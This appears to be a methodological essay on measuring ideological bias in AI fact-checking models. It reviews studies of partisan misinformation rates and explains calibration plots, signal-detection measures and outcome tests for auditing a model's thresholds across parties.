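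Tech Policy Press' *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* quotes the *Washington Post* on two complaints critics make about the labels in such research. The fact-checkers may lean liberal, or the list of fake news sites may include too many conservative ones. The usual reply is that the gap remains when Republicans do the rating, which answers the first complaint well but the second only weakly. If the list includes most of the junk sites popular on the right but misses many of those popular on the left, links to the missing sites go uncounted, however fair the raters are. Choosing the sites with the most traffic limited the researchers' discretion, but someone still had to decide which sites counted as fake news. Republican raters may also have marked down some obscure right-wing sites only because they were unfamiliar.

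Outlet ratings also cannot replace ratings of individual claims, and they miss falsehoods posted without a link. The study therefore measures how much each group relied on distrusted sources.

The researchers found the same association in seven other datasets from Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments between 2016 and 2023. One of these, a survey experiment in 16 countries, avoids the problem with links, and it found that conservatives shared more unambiguously false claims about COVID-19 than liberals did. Conservative politicians in the United States, Britain and Germany also linked to lower-quality news sites than liberal politicians did. This consistency makes it unlikely that the result is specific to one election or one list of sites, though it is weaker evidence than seven independent studies with separate sets of labels would be.

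None of this explains why the groups differ. Rao, Morstatter and Lerman (2022), in *Partisan asymmetries in exposure to misinformation*, found that conservatives on Twitter were more likely both to see and to share misinformation about COVID-19. In the American survey data in *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, trust in conservative news outlets predicted false beliefs about the disease, and conservatism no longer did once the analysis accounted for trust in the media. Some of the difference may therefore come from what people hear. That wouldn't change the base rate, since a false claim is false wherever the speaker got it. But it matters for predicting whether the rate will last, because a group's sources of information can change faster than its temperament.

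### Posts flagged on X

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied posts instead of links and used the judgments of X users instead of fact-checkers. They took every English-language Community Note from January 2023 to June 2024 that called a post misleading, if they could assign the user who posted it to a party. This gave 218,382 notes on 162,228 posts by 39,140 users. They treated a post as misleading if the bridging algorithm had rated a note on it helpful, which requires approval from raters who usually disagree.

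| | Republican posts | Democratic posts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes proposed | about 131,100 (60%) | about 87,200 (40%) | 1.5 |
| Share of those notes rated helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% | 1.5 |
| Notes rated helpful | 13,658 (70%) | 5,911 (30%) | 2.3 |

In the main result, Republicans had 2.3 times as many flagged posts as Democrats. (The totals match the number of helpful notes, so a post with two helpful notes may count twice.) The 2.3 figure is the product of two ratios, each about 1.5. These ratios need separate defences because one reflects the choices of the people who write notes and the other reflects the verdicts of the people who rate them.

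A proposed note is poor evidence that a post is misleading. Users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts during the period, and only 13 reached helpful status. If the researchers had stopped at the first row of the table, a critic could have attributed the whole gap to Democratic users who had spare time to write notes.

Their answer to that charge relies on the second row. The gap grew between the first row and the third. If an excess of Democratic writers had been flagging Republican posts on flimsy grounds, the gap should have shrunk, because raters from both sides should have rejected more of those notes. After adjusting for the topic and for the poster's verified status, follower count and volume of posts, the researchers found that the odds of a note being rated helpful were 63% higher on a Republican's post. Comparing helpful rates is a form of outcome test, a method with its own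 problems.

This is a strong reply to the simplest version of the charge, but two other explanations remain. First, raters judge the note, not the post. If the people who write notes on Democratic posts cite weaker sources or argue from opinion, their notes will fail even when the posts are false. Second, Republican raters may be more willing to correct their own side. Suppose they approve a sound note against a Republican 30% of the time, while Democratic raters approve a sound note against a Democrat 20% of the time. If each note needs approval from its target's own side, Republican posts will be flagged 1.5 times as often for the same number of falsehoods. There is no particular reason to believe Republicans are more self-critical, but the helpful rates alone can't rule it out.

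### Flagged posts and posts made

The 2.3 is also a ratio of counts, so it has to be adjusted for how much each party posts. To check whether Republicans were posting more, the researchers drew 474,394 English-language posts containing the word "the", dated from 2014 to November 2024, and inferred each author's party. The Republican share had risen considerably since Elon Musk bought the platform in 2022, but Democrats were still posting more. On that evidence, the gap per post is at least as large as the gap in counts.

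The comparison is rougher than it looks. The researchers assigned accounts in the random sample to parties by a single method, based on which politicians each account follows. That method gives a ratio of 1.7 for the notes instead of 2.3, so 1.7 is the figure to compare with the random sample. Most posts containing "the" also don't make political claims that anyone could check. Notes also tend to go to widely seen posts, so if Republican posts reached larger audiences in 2023 and 2024, they would have attracted more notes at the same level of accuracy. The adjustment for follower count in the table's second row doesn't correct for this, because audience size affects the first row.

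The party labels are themselves estimates. The main analysis combined three methods:

1. The first counts the Republican and Democratic public figures an account follows. Mosleh and Rand (2022), in *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, used accounts' follows in a related way, scoring users by how PolitiFact had rated the politicians they followed.
2. The second places each account on an ideological scale, again from its social connections. Scores run from −2.5 to 2.5, and the researchers counted those above 1 as Republican and all others as Democratic.
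3. When these two disagreed or one was missing, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, read the user's 500 latest posts and inferred a leaning.

An account stayed in the data only if two methods agreed on its party. The ratio of Republican to Democratic flagged posts is 1.7 using the first method alone, 2.1 using the second, and 2.3 using both. The combined ratio may be higher because requiring agreement removes some labelling errors. Random errors assign some Republican falsehoods to Democrats and some Democratic falsehoods to Republicans, which shrinks any real gap. If the true ratio were 2.3 and one flagged post in ten were assigned to the wrong party, the measured ratio would be 1.9. But the ratio could also be inflated if the language model is more likely to label an account Republican because it posts false claims about vaccines or elections. An evaluator can avoid this problem by determining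 party membership from something other than the posts being judged, such as voter registration or a seat in Congress.

### Who asks for notes and who writes them

Evidence about the note-writers' choices comes from a feature that X introduced in July 2024, after the period Renault and colleagues studied. Any user with a verified phone number can now request a note on a post, and once a post has five requests, X alerts its most successful note-writers. In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 98,685 English-language posts that had passed that threshold by May 2025. Unlike the earlier data, the request data include posts that could have received a note but did not.

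Writers put notes on 53.6% of the requested posts, but the requests probably prompted notes on only 12%. Political posts had 29% lower odds of getting one than other posts. On a scale from −1 for Democratic to 1 for Republican, the accounts that wrote the requested posts averaged −0.035, close to the middle. The average was 0.023 for posts that got notes and −0.095 for those that did not, so writers leaned slightly towards Republican targets. With other features held constant, a post by a firmly Republican account had 11% higher odds of getting a note than one by a firmly Democratic account.

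That difference is much smaller than the ratio of 1.5 in proposed notes, but the two figures measure different things. Chuai and colleagues compared posts that users had already picked out, and their model also controlled for how misleading GPT-4.1 judged each post to be and how often PolitiFact had faulted the politicians its author followed. Posts whose authors followed only politicians with poor ratings had 88% higher odds of a note than posts whose authors followed only politicians with good ratings. Authors who follow poorly rated politicians are more often conservative, so controlling for these ratings removes some of the party difference. It also brings PolitiFact's judgments back into data that were supposed to be free of them. The researchers could infer a party for only 46% of the posts' authors.

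Whether a post received a note was a weak indicator of whether it was misleading. GPT-4.1 scored posts from 0 to 1 for how misleading they were, and those with notes averaged 0.405, compared with 0.389 for those without. The model is imperfect and agreed with student annotators on 80% of a validation sample, but a real difference between the two sets of posts should still have been visible. Misleading posts are identified mostly later, when notes receive helpful status.

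How uneven would the flagging have to be to explain away the gap? Leaving aside true posts that were flagged by mistake, the relation is:

ratio of flagged posts = ratio of posts made × ratio of base rates × ratio of flagging rates

The flagging rate is the chance that a misleading post ends up with a helpful note. If Republicans and Democrats posted equally often and were equally accurate, a misleading Republican post would need to be 2.3 times as likely as a misleading Democratic one to get a helpful note to produce the observed gap, or 1.7 times as likely on the lower estimate. If the flagging rates differed by a factor of 1.5, a difference in base rates would remain on either estimate, though on the lower one it would be only 1.1 to 1. Republicans therefore most likely have a higher base rate of misleading posts among the posts that attract notes, but the size of the difference is uncertain.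 Having a balanced panel rate a few thousand randomly sampled posts from each party would measure it better than collecting another 200,000 notes.

### Surveys, and who picks the questions

Other researchers have surveyed people's beliefs. For years, these surveys found that American conservatives held more false beliefs than liberals, but many of the questions were about the climate, weapons of mass destruction in Iraq or Barack Obama's birthplace, subjects on which prominent Republicans had misled people. A survey about falsehoods popular on the left might have found more false beliefs among liberals.

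Garrett and Bond (2021), in *Susceptibility of Conservatives to Political Misperceptions*, used social media engagement to choose which topics to test. Every two weeks in the first half of 2019, they took the 5,000 news stories with the most engagement and picked 20 viral ones, 10 true and 10 false. They asked a panel of 1,204 Americans to judge a short statement based on each story, for a total of 240 statements over twelve rounds. Separately, Democratic and Republican raters said which party each statement would help if it were true.

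Conservatives were worse at telling true statements from false ones and more inclined to call everything true. But the true statements helped the left more often than the right (65% versus 10%), while the false ones helped the right more often than the left (46% versus 23%).

With that mix, equally biased people will get unequal scores. For example, a liberal and a conservative who cannot tell truth from falsehood might each believe 80% of the statements that help their own side, 40% of those that help the other side and 60% of the neutral ones.

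| | Liberal | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| True statements believed | 71% | 49% |
| False statements believed | 55% | 65% |

The liberal looks fairly discerning and the conservative looks worse than a coin toss, even though neither knows anything and their biases are identical. Real respondents did know something, and a gap between conservatives and liberals remained after Garrett and Bond adjusted for the slant of the statements. Ohio State University's *Conservatives more susceptible to believing falsehoods* (2021) calls the remaining gap slight and reports that Garrett said the data could not explain it.

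The mix of true and false statements that helped each side is more interesting to an evaluator than what people believed. The percentages imply that about 55 false and 12 true statements helped the right, while about 28 false and 78 true ones helped the left. So 82% of the statements that helped the right were false, compared with 26% of those that helped the left. These are not base rates, because the researchers had decided in advance that half of all the statements would be false. If their selection amounted to random draws from the true viral stories and from the false ones, the odds of falsehood would still be about 13 times as high for stories that helped the right as for those that helped the left. Under the same assumption, if only one viral story in ten were false, the base rates would be roughly 34% for stories that helped the right and 4% for those that helped the left.

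That difference is huge, but there are reasons not to rely on it. Garrett and Bond chose stories with a clear answer and wrote the statements themselves. A story that helps the right doesn't have to come from a Republican. In 2019, with Trump in the White House, accurate reports of the government's failures helped Democrats. The researchers say the effect of the party in power is an open question.

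Other experiments remove the lopsidedness by design. Guay and Johnston (2021), in *Ideological Asymmetries and the Determinants of Politically Motivated Reasoning*, ran two national survey experiments to test whether conservatives resist unwelcome evidence more than liberals do, on issues including abortion, gun control, immigration and the minimum wage. In one task, respondents read the results of a study and had to recognise, for example, that 107 successes against 21 failures is a better record than 223 against 75. The researchers varied whether the correct reading favoured the left or the right. Respondents did better when the correct answer suited their politics, and there was little evidence that this effect was stronger among conservatives. Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues (2023), in *A Replication of Ideological Asymmetries and the Determinants of Politically Motivated Reasoning*,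 reanalysed the data and found the results robust. They had suspected that a difference in numeracy might be hiding a difference in bias, but Democrats and Republicans scored almost the same on the survey's arithmetic questions.

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants in total. In each experiment, people judged nearly identical information that either supported or challenged their politics. Liberals and conservatives favoured their own side to a similar degree.

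Baron and Jost (2019) replied in *False Equivalence* that the original experimenters had not chosen their issues and materials to look for differences between left and right, and that their choices tended to hide any that existed. They argued that a fair comparison would need a large sample of topics, representative of political disagreement as a whole. Ditto (2019) answered in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* that the experiments covered most of the major disputes in American politics, from capital punishment to taxes, and that nobody could list all political opinions in order to sample them. He added that if psychologists, who are mostly liberal, had let their own views affect the choice of topics, they could just as easily have made conservatives look worse.

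Baron and Jost also argued that it can be rational to doubt evidence that contradicts what you already have good reason to believe. Ditto accepts that prior beliefs should affect people's conclusions, but says they should not determine how people rate a study's quality. His meta-analysis therefore included only experiments in which people rated the information itself. This weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it, because an unlikely result can be a good reason to doubt a study's methods. For example, a physicist who reads that a particle travelled faster than light is right to suspect the equipment.

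Each side is right about the choice of topics, but for a different question. A researcher who wants to know whether people treat equal evidence equally should hold the evidence equal, even though it seldom is in real politics. Finding out which group is more often wrong requires claims in the proportions in which they circulate, as Baron and Jost say. Two groups can be equally biased and still differ in accuracy, as the imaginary liberal and conservative show. An evaluator who cites the experiments as proof that the parties are equally truthful, or Garrett and Bond as proof that conservatives are more biased, has therefore misread the research.

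Comparing the average liberal with the average conservative can also hide differences within each group. *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation* (Iyer, 2024) describes a study of 139 news stories on Twitter in which people at both ideological extremes were more likely than moderates to believe the false ones.

### Parties in 26 countries

Because the United States has two main parties, "the right" and "the Republican Party" are nearly the same thing there, so American data can't show whether a gap in accuracy is a feature of right-wing politics in general or of one party at one time. Törnberg and Chueri (2025), in *When Do Parties Lie?*, could separate the two by comparing 177 parties in 26 mostly European countries. They used 32 million tweets that 8,198 members of parliament posted between 2017 and 2022.

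The researchers collected the links to news sites that each party's members had shared, scored each site from 0 to 1 for factual reliability, and averaged the scores for each party. The scores came mainly from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. The researchers then modelled how a party's average varied with its left-right economic position and its populism, meaning how strongly it presented politics as a conflict between a pure people and a corrupt elite.

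Populist parties on the economic right linked to less reliable sites than those on the economic left, but economic position made no difference among parties that were not populist. Radical-right parties had the lowest predicted reliability score, significantly below every other type except conservative and single-issue parties. Left-wing populists did no worse than mainstream parties, although an earlier three-country study that Törnberg and Chueri cite found that populists on both sides shared more unreliable links, with right-wing populists sharing the most.

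They conclude that right-wing politics as such has no link to misinformation, but their model supports a narrower claim. The model lets the effect of economic position vary with populism, so its left–right coefficient describes only parties with no populism at all. Before the adjustments, parties further to the right did share somewhat less reliable sources on average. The result therefore places the difference mostly in the populist part of the right, rather than clearing the right as a whole. An evaluator would have little basis for applying the American gap to a non-populist centre-right party in Europe.

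The labels are again the weak point. Of the 18 million links, most led back to Twitter, and only 582,148 led to sites with a rating. One website's staff produced most of the ratings. Törnberg and Chueri did have a coder read 250 of the articles without seeing the ratings, and the coder found most, but not all, of those from the least reliable sites misleading. The measure also leaves out falsehoods in the text of the tweets themselves.

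### How far a base rate reaches

Base rates can vary widely between topics. In the Community Notes data, Republicans wrote 82% of the flagged posts about health (4.5 for every Democratic one) and 64% of those about the economy (1.8 for every Democratic one). An evaluator who tested a model on economic claims but expected the health ratio would wrongly conclude that the model was too lenient toward Republicans.

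The date of a measurement matters for a similar reason. Trump supporters had an obvious motive to share false claims about a stolen election in late 2020, and Reason suggests that Democrats were more willing to share dubious excuses for Hillary Clinton's defeat after 2016. But which party holds power probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The viral falsehoods of 2019 mostly helped the right while a Republican was president, and Republican posts drew more helpful notes in 2023 and 2024, when a Democrat was president. None of these measurements covers 2026, and researchers have lost the free access to Twitter's data that made several of them possible.

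The figures also don't carry over from one set of speakers to another. People who post election hashtags are unusual, and the *Nature* study warns against applying its result to the average conservative or liberal. A developer who wants to audit a model on statements by members of Congress needs to sample those statements to estimate their base rate.

Once there is evidence about a particular claim, even a perfect base rate adds little. In the running example, 40% of B's claims and 20% of A's are false. Suppose a fact-checker finds an official record that is ten times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. The probability that the claim is false then drops to about 6% if B made it and 2% if A did, so the right verdict is the same for both.

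## Comparing the model's errors and thresholds across groups

Once the labels are sound and the evaluator knows how the claims entered the test set, they can examine the model. A gap in its error rates between the parties may mean that the model judges one party's claims less accurately, or that it calls them false on less evidence. The gap may also exist only because the parties make different kinds of claims.

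### Plotting calibration for each party

The evaluator asks the model how likely each claim is to be false, using the same wording and settings for both parties, and sorts the answers into bins such as 0–20% and 20–40%. For each party and bin, the evaluator plots the share of claims that are false against the average probability the model gave. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes this plot, called a reliability diagram. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses a smooth curve instead of bins, with histograms underneath that show where the curve is based on very few answers.

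Suppose one model is calibrated for claims from Party A but doubles the odds of falsehood for claims from Party B, while a second model halves those odds.

| Probability the model gives | A's claims that are false | B's claims that are false, suspicious model | B's claims that are false, lenient model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 18% |
| 30% | 30% | 18% | 46% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 67% |
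| 70% | 70% | 54% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 95% |

The suspicious model's curve for B falls below the diagonal, furthest in the middle, and the lenient model's curve rises above it. If the suspicious model calls a claim false when it predicts at least a 50% chance that the claim is false, its real threshold is 50% for A and 33% for B. When the curves for both parties fall below the diagonal together, the model has the general fault of being too suspicious, not a political bias.

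A gap between the curves can also appear when a model ignores party. Suppose a model starts from the overall base rate of 30% and then weighs only the evidence about each claim. Of the claims it rates 50% likely to be false, 37% of A's and 61% of B's will be false. The plot makes the model look harsh on A and lenient on B, even though the model treats the same evidence the same way for both parties. Ignoring party cannot produce the opposite pattern in this example, so a curve for B that lies below A's is much stronger evidence of bias against B.

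A balanced test set, in which half of each party's claims are false, distorts calibration, as it does precision, unless the evaluator weights the claims back to their real proportions. Among the claims that a calibrated model gives a 50% chance of being false, 80% of A's and 60% of B's would be false in the balanced set.

The evaluator must split the data by party, not by a more convenient variable. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) checked how well an older language model, Falcon-40B, predicted survey respondents' feelings towards the American parties. Across age groups, the calibration slopes ranged from 0.61 to 0.98, where 1 is ideal, and the model passed. But when respondents were grouped by their own party, some slopes were far from 1 and some had the wrong sign.

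Each bin needs many claims for its measured share to be precise. With 100 claims, a measured share of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so four or five wide bins are usually better than ten narrow ones.

### Separating skill from leaning

A model can be poorly calibrated and still good at telling true claims from false ones. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small open models on trivia questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a lower calibration error than Mistral-7B-Instruct (0.089 against 0.112), but Mistral's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better, with a sensitivity of 1.97 against 1.39. Mistral's lead may be much smaller, since its sensitivity fell to around 1.5 when Cacioli grouped the data differently. Still, the two models need different fixes, and you can't tell that from calibration error alone.

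Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, keeps skill and leaning apart. It treats each claim as giving the judge some amount of evidence of falsehood. False claims give more on average, but the two bell curves overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the amount of evidence at which the judge starts saying "false", measured from the midpoint between the curves. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the standard formulas, which in terms of claims are:

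d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. A positive c means the judge is reluctant to call claims false, and a negative c means the judge is quick to call them false.

The even-handed judge from the running example catches 80% of each party's false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. Suppose two other models match those rates on party A's claims but wrongly flag 18% of party B's true claims.

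| Judge, on B's claims | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed judge | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Less skilled on B | 68% | 18% | 1.38 | 0.22 |
| Leans against B | 89% | 18% | 2.14 | −0.16 |

Both models wrongly flag B's honest speakers equally often. The less skilled model also misses more of B's falsehoods, and better evidence about the subjects B discusses would help it. The biased model is skilled enough to tell B's true statements from false ones, but it uses a lower threshold for flagging B's statements as false.

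A model's leaning can go unnoticed in its accuracy score, or even raise it. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how a vision-language model rates damaged buildings, points out that calling buildings "unsafe" more readily can raise accuracy on a test set full of unsafe buildings, even if the model is no better at telling safe from unsafe. Fact-checkers' archives are full of false claims, so tests drawn from them can have the same problem. If 80% of the test claims are false, the leaning model in the table scores 88% and the even-handed judge 82%. If 80% are true, the leaning model scores 83% and the even-handed judge 88%.

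Small samples sometimes give a detection rate of exactly 100% or a false-alarm rate of zero, which makes z infinite. The usual correction, which *FearCaut-Qwen* also uses, adds 0.5 to the number of claims flagged and 1 to the total, so 30 out of 30 becomes 30.5 out of 31.

When people judge news headlines, their politics seem to affect their readiness to answer "true" (the criterion, c) more than their ability to tell true from false (d′). *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* found in an experiment that participants were readier to call a headline true if it suited their ideology, but found no credible effect on how well they told true from false. *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 31 studies, also links headlines that suit people's politics with a tendency to answer "true". Language models might behave differently,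 but an auditor has good reason to look at c as well as d′.

The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, but they were not for any of Cacioli's three models. If the amount of evidence against a claim varies more among false claims than among true ones, the measured d′ changes whenever the criterion does. With a ratio of widths typical of Cacioli's results, a judge who becomes stricter about saying "false" can raise the measured d′ from about 1.7 to 1.8 without getting better at telling true claims from false ones. An evaluator who has the model's probabilities can avoid this by trying every threshold and comparing the whole curve of detection rates against false-alarm rates for each party.

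### One threshold, two standards of evidence

Even a judge with the same skill on both parties' claims, and no wish except to be right, will have unequal error rates. If p is the base rate and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the criterion that gives the most correct verdicts is:

c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, derive this formula and warn that a criterion is only ever optimal for a particular goal, here accuracy. For a judge with a d′ of 2, the results are:

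| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 40% |
| Best criterion c | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Detection rate | 62% | 79% |
| False-alarm rate | 4.5% | 11.5% |
| Share of claims called false | 16% | 38% |
| Precision | 77% | 82% |

This judge wrongly flags B's true claims 2.5 times as often as A's, even though it uses the same threshold for both groups, flagging any claim that is more than 50% likely to be false. B's claims start with a 40% chance of being false and A's with a 20% chance, so B's need less evidence to pass 50%. The judge flags a claim from A only if the evidence is more than 4 times as likely to turn up when the claim is false as when it is true. For B, the ratio only has to exceed 1.5. Evidence with a ratio of 2 would make a claim from B 57% likely to be false and the same claim from A 33% likely, so the judge would flag only the claim from B.

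If the judge takes the speaker's party into account, a single probability threshold therefore results in different standards of evidence for the two parties. By the definition of ideological bias used here, this judge is biased against B, however accurate the verdicts are.

A judge who ignored party and started from the overall base rate would use a criterion of 0.42 for everyone, catching 72% of each party's false claims and wrongly flagging 7.7% of the true ones. That judge would make about 278 mistakes in the 2,000 claims, compared with 266 for the ideal judge, so treating the parties alike adds only 12 mistakes. Whether a judge may use party as evidence is a separate question, but a swap test can show whether a model does.

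In Locke and Robinson's version of the formula, how bad each kind of mistake is enters in the same way as the base rates. If wrongly flagging a claim is four times as bad as missing one, both criteria rise by 0.69. The gap between them stays at 0.49 because it depends only on d′ and the two base rates. If the model of two bell curves fits both parties equally well, using base rates accurately cannot produce a larger gap.

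The judge who flags every shaky claim and no solid one, without looking at the party, shows why that proviso matters. That judge's detection and false-alarm rates are 60% and 10% for A, and 90% and 40% for B. The formulas give a d′ of 1.53 for both parties, but a criterion of 0.51 for A and −0.51 for B. This difference in criterion looks like a severe leaning against B, but it arises only because more of B's claims, both true and false, are shaky.

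Evaluators can solve this problem by measuring the evidence directly. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models choose to act, gives each question an evidence score and plots how often the model answers yes at each score. The slope of the curve corresponds to sensitivity, and the score at which the model switches from mostly no to mostly yes corresponds to the criterion. For fact-checking, raters who aren't told who the speaker is could score the evidence against each claim. The evaluator could then plot how often the model labels claims false at each score, with one curve for each party. For the judge of shaky and solid claims, the two curves would coincide. If a model's curve for B lies to the left of its curve for A, the model labels B's claims false on weaker evidence than A's.

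### Becker's outcome test and the threshold test

On many platforms nobody checks the claims that the model passed, so the evaluator can't calculate detection or false-alarm rates. The outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed for studying discrimination, needs only the outcomes of one kind of decision, such as the claims that were flagged. If a bank's loans to a minority are repaid more often than its other loans, the bank has probably demanded more of minority applicants. Flagging, unlike a loan, is a penalty, so if B's flagged claims prove false less often than A's, the model has probably applied a lower threshold for flagging B's claims.

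The test works for the judge of shaky and solid claims, since 60% of the claims it flags are false for each party. The ideal judge uses a 50% threshold for both parties, but the claims it flags are false 77% of the time for A and 82% for B, so the test wrongly indicates a lower threshold for A.

This is another case of infra-marginality, because the test averages over all the claims above the bar, not just those close to it. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a starker example from policing. In this example, white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search everyone above 10% will find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of black drivers. An outcome test would wrongly find discrimination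 against black drivers, since the officers apply the same threshold to both groups.

Their threshold test tries to estimate the bar itself. It models each traffic stop in three steps:

1. The officer sees some evidence, which implies a probability that the driver has contraband. These probabilities follow a distribution whose average and spread depend on the driver's race and the police department.
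2. The officer searches if the probability is above a threshold for that race in that department.
3. The search finds contraband with that same probability.

The researchers then look for the distributions and thresholds that best explain the search rates and success rates in every department. From 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina, they estimated average search thresholds of 15% for white drivers, 7% for black drivers and 6% for Hispanic drivers. In Raleigh, officers found contraband in 16% of searches of black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers, so a plain outcome test suggests bias against white drivers. The threshold test estimated thresholds of 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests bias against black drivers. Nobody observed the true thresholds, so the Raleigh result depends on the model being right.

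An evaluator could adapt the test to fact-checking by replacing departments with topics. But with ten topics and only two parties, the model has 42 unknown quantities and only 40 observed rates to estimate them from, so the answer would depend partly on the evaluator's prior assumptions. Adding a third group, such as independents, gives 54 unknowns and 60 rates. The test also takes considerable statistical knowledge to run, as *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) points out. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) presents a faster version, but it still requires that knowledge.

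### The robust outcome test

Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, found a much simpler repair, which is to compare how often the judge flags each party as well as how often the flags are right. In terms of flagging, their theorem says the following. Suppose the judge flags a claim when its probability of being false, given everything the judge knows, reaches a threshold that may differ by party. The threshold for B must be lower than the threshold for A if:

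1. the judge flags a larger share of B's claims than of A's, and
2. B's flagged claims prove false less often than A's.

The theorem assumes that, as the probability of falsehood rises, the share of claims that come from B either only rises or only falls. Roughly, this means the judge finds both parties' claims equally easy to tell apart. The ideal-judge example satisfies this assumption.

Gaebler and Goel prove this in their supporting information by showing that if the threshold for B is not lower, one of the conditions must fail.

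- If B has the lower base rate, its claims are shifted towards low probabilities. With equal thresholds, the judge would flag B no more often than A, and a higher threshold for B would only reduce its share. The first condition fails.
- If B has the higher base rate, then with equal thresholds its flagged claims would be false at least as often as A's. A higher threshold for B would only make them false more often. The second condition fails.

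The evaluator doesn't need to know which party has the higher base rate, because one of the two comparisons always gives the correct direction of bias. When the two agree, the conclusion is safe.

When the assumption fails, both comparisons can point to the same wrong conclusion. Simoiu and colleagues construct an example in which officers search red drivers more often than blue ones (71% against 64%) and find contraband on them less often (39% against 44%). Those figures fit a lower search threshold for red drivers, but they fit a lower threshold for blue drivers equally well if guilt is easier to see in the blue group. In fact-checking, this could happen if A mostly quoted official statistics, which are either right or wrong, while B mostly made vague claims about causes.

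Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption using data on loans, bail, police searches and law school admissions. It held approximately in all four, and the test almost never gave the wrong direction of bias in simulations based on the same data. The assumption may not hold for political claims, so an evaluator should check it there too if the data allow. Gaebler and Goel also applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California. It indicated discrimination against black people by 33 of 56 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32. The plain outcome test indicated discrimination against white people by about a third of the agencies.

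In exchange for this reliability, the test often gives no answer, especially when base rates differ a lot. Suppose the ideal judge became biased against B and lowered its threshold for B from 50% to 40%. It would flag more of B's claims, but B's flagged claims would still be false slightly more often than A's. The second condition holds only when the threshold for B falls below about 39%. An inconclusive result therefore does not show that the judge is unbiased.

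Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, studied decisions at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with two refinements that an auditor could copy. They kept only the 10,416 submissions whose review scores were near the cut-off, where averages are better evidence of the bar. They also tracked what happened to the rejected papers. In fact-checking, an auditor could similarly verify some of the borderline claims that the model passed. If the bar is lower for B, B's passed claims should be false less often too.

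Papers with no author from a top-25 institution were 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less likely to be accepted than papers with the same scores, but none of 27 planned comparisons of later outcomes showed that they had been held to a higher standard. Ibrahim and colleagues do not take this as proof that the decisions were fair. The gap was 3.4 points where a preprint had revealed the authors' names and 0.2 points elsewhere, which suggests that the people deciding used prestige as a guide to quality. If that guide is accurate, the marginal papers from both groups will be equally good, and an outcome test will not detect the bias. The test would also miss bias in a model that used party as an accurate guide to falsehood.

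### What the test shows about Community Notes

Renault and colleagues' count of Community Notes can be used for this test. The decision is a user's choice to propose a note on a post, and the outcome is whether the note reaches helpful status. A lower bar for Republicans would show up as a higher rate of proposed notes on their posts and a lower success rate for those notes. The first condition appears to hold, since 60% of the proposed notes were on Republican posts even though Democrats posted more. The second does not, since notes on Republican posts succeeded 10.4% of the time, against 6.8% for notes on Democratic posts, so the test is inconclusive.

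The test does not support Renault and colleagues' conclusion that the partisan make-up of the contributors cannot explain the pattern. If Republican posts have a higher base rate of misleading claims, writers could set a somewhat lower bar for those posts and still see more of their notes on them succeed, as the judge with a 40% threshold did. The figures do not support the critics either. Becker's test on its own would even suggest that writers set a lower bar for Democratic posts, but a difference in base rates could also produce that result.

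The test also needs unbiased outcomes, but helpful status is a judgment by other users. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta examined 60 notes on posts that spread a false rumour about the vote count. Fifty-one debunked the rumour, citing sources such as the county's official results, but none of the 60 reached helpful status. An outcome test would count all 60 as mistaken flags. A note's quality may also affect whether it reaches helpful status. R Street Institute found that 18.0% of notes by AI accounts reached helpful status between September 2025 and March 2026, compared with 8.9% of notes by people, although the AI accounts may also have chosen easier posts.

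### Matching the claims

Suppose a model wrongly flags 5% of easy true claims and 20% of hard ones, whichever party makes them. If party A makes 800 true claims, of which 160 are hard, and party B makes 600, of which 400 are hard, the false-alarm rate is 8% for A and 15% for B. The gap disappears when the evaluator compares the parties on easy and hard claims separately.

An evaluator can match each claim from group A with one from group B that is on the same topic, of the same type (a statistic, a quotation, a claim about causes) and equally hard to check. People who aren't shown the speaker or the model's verdict should rate how hard each claim is to check. The model's own uncertainty is a bad measure of this difficulty, because a model biased against group B might be wrongly uncertain about that group's true claims.

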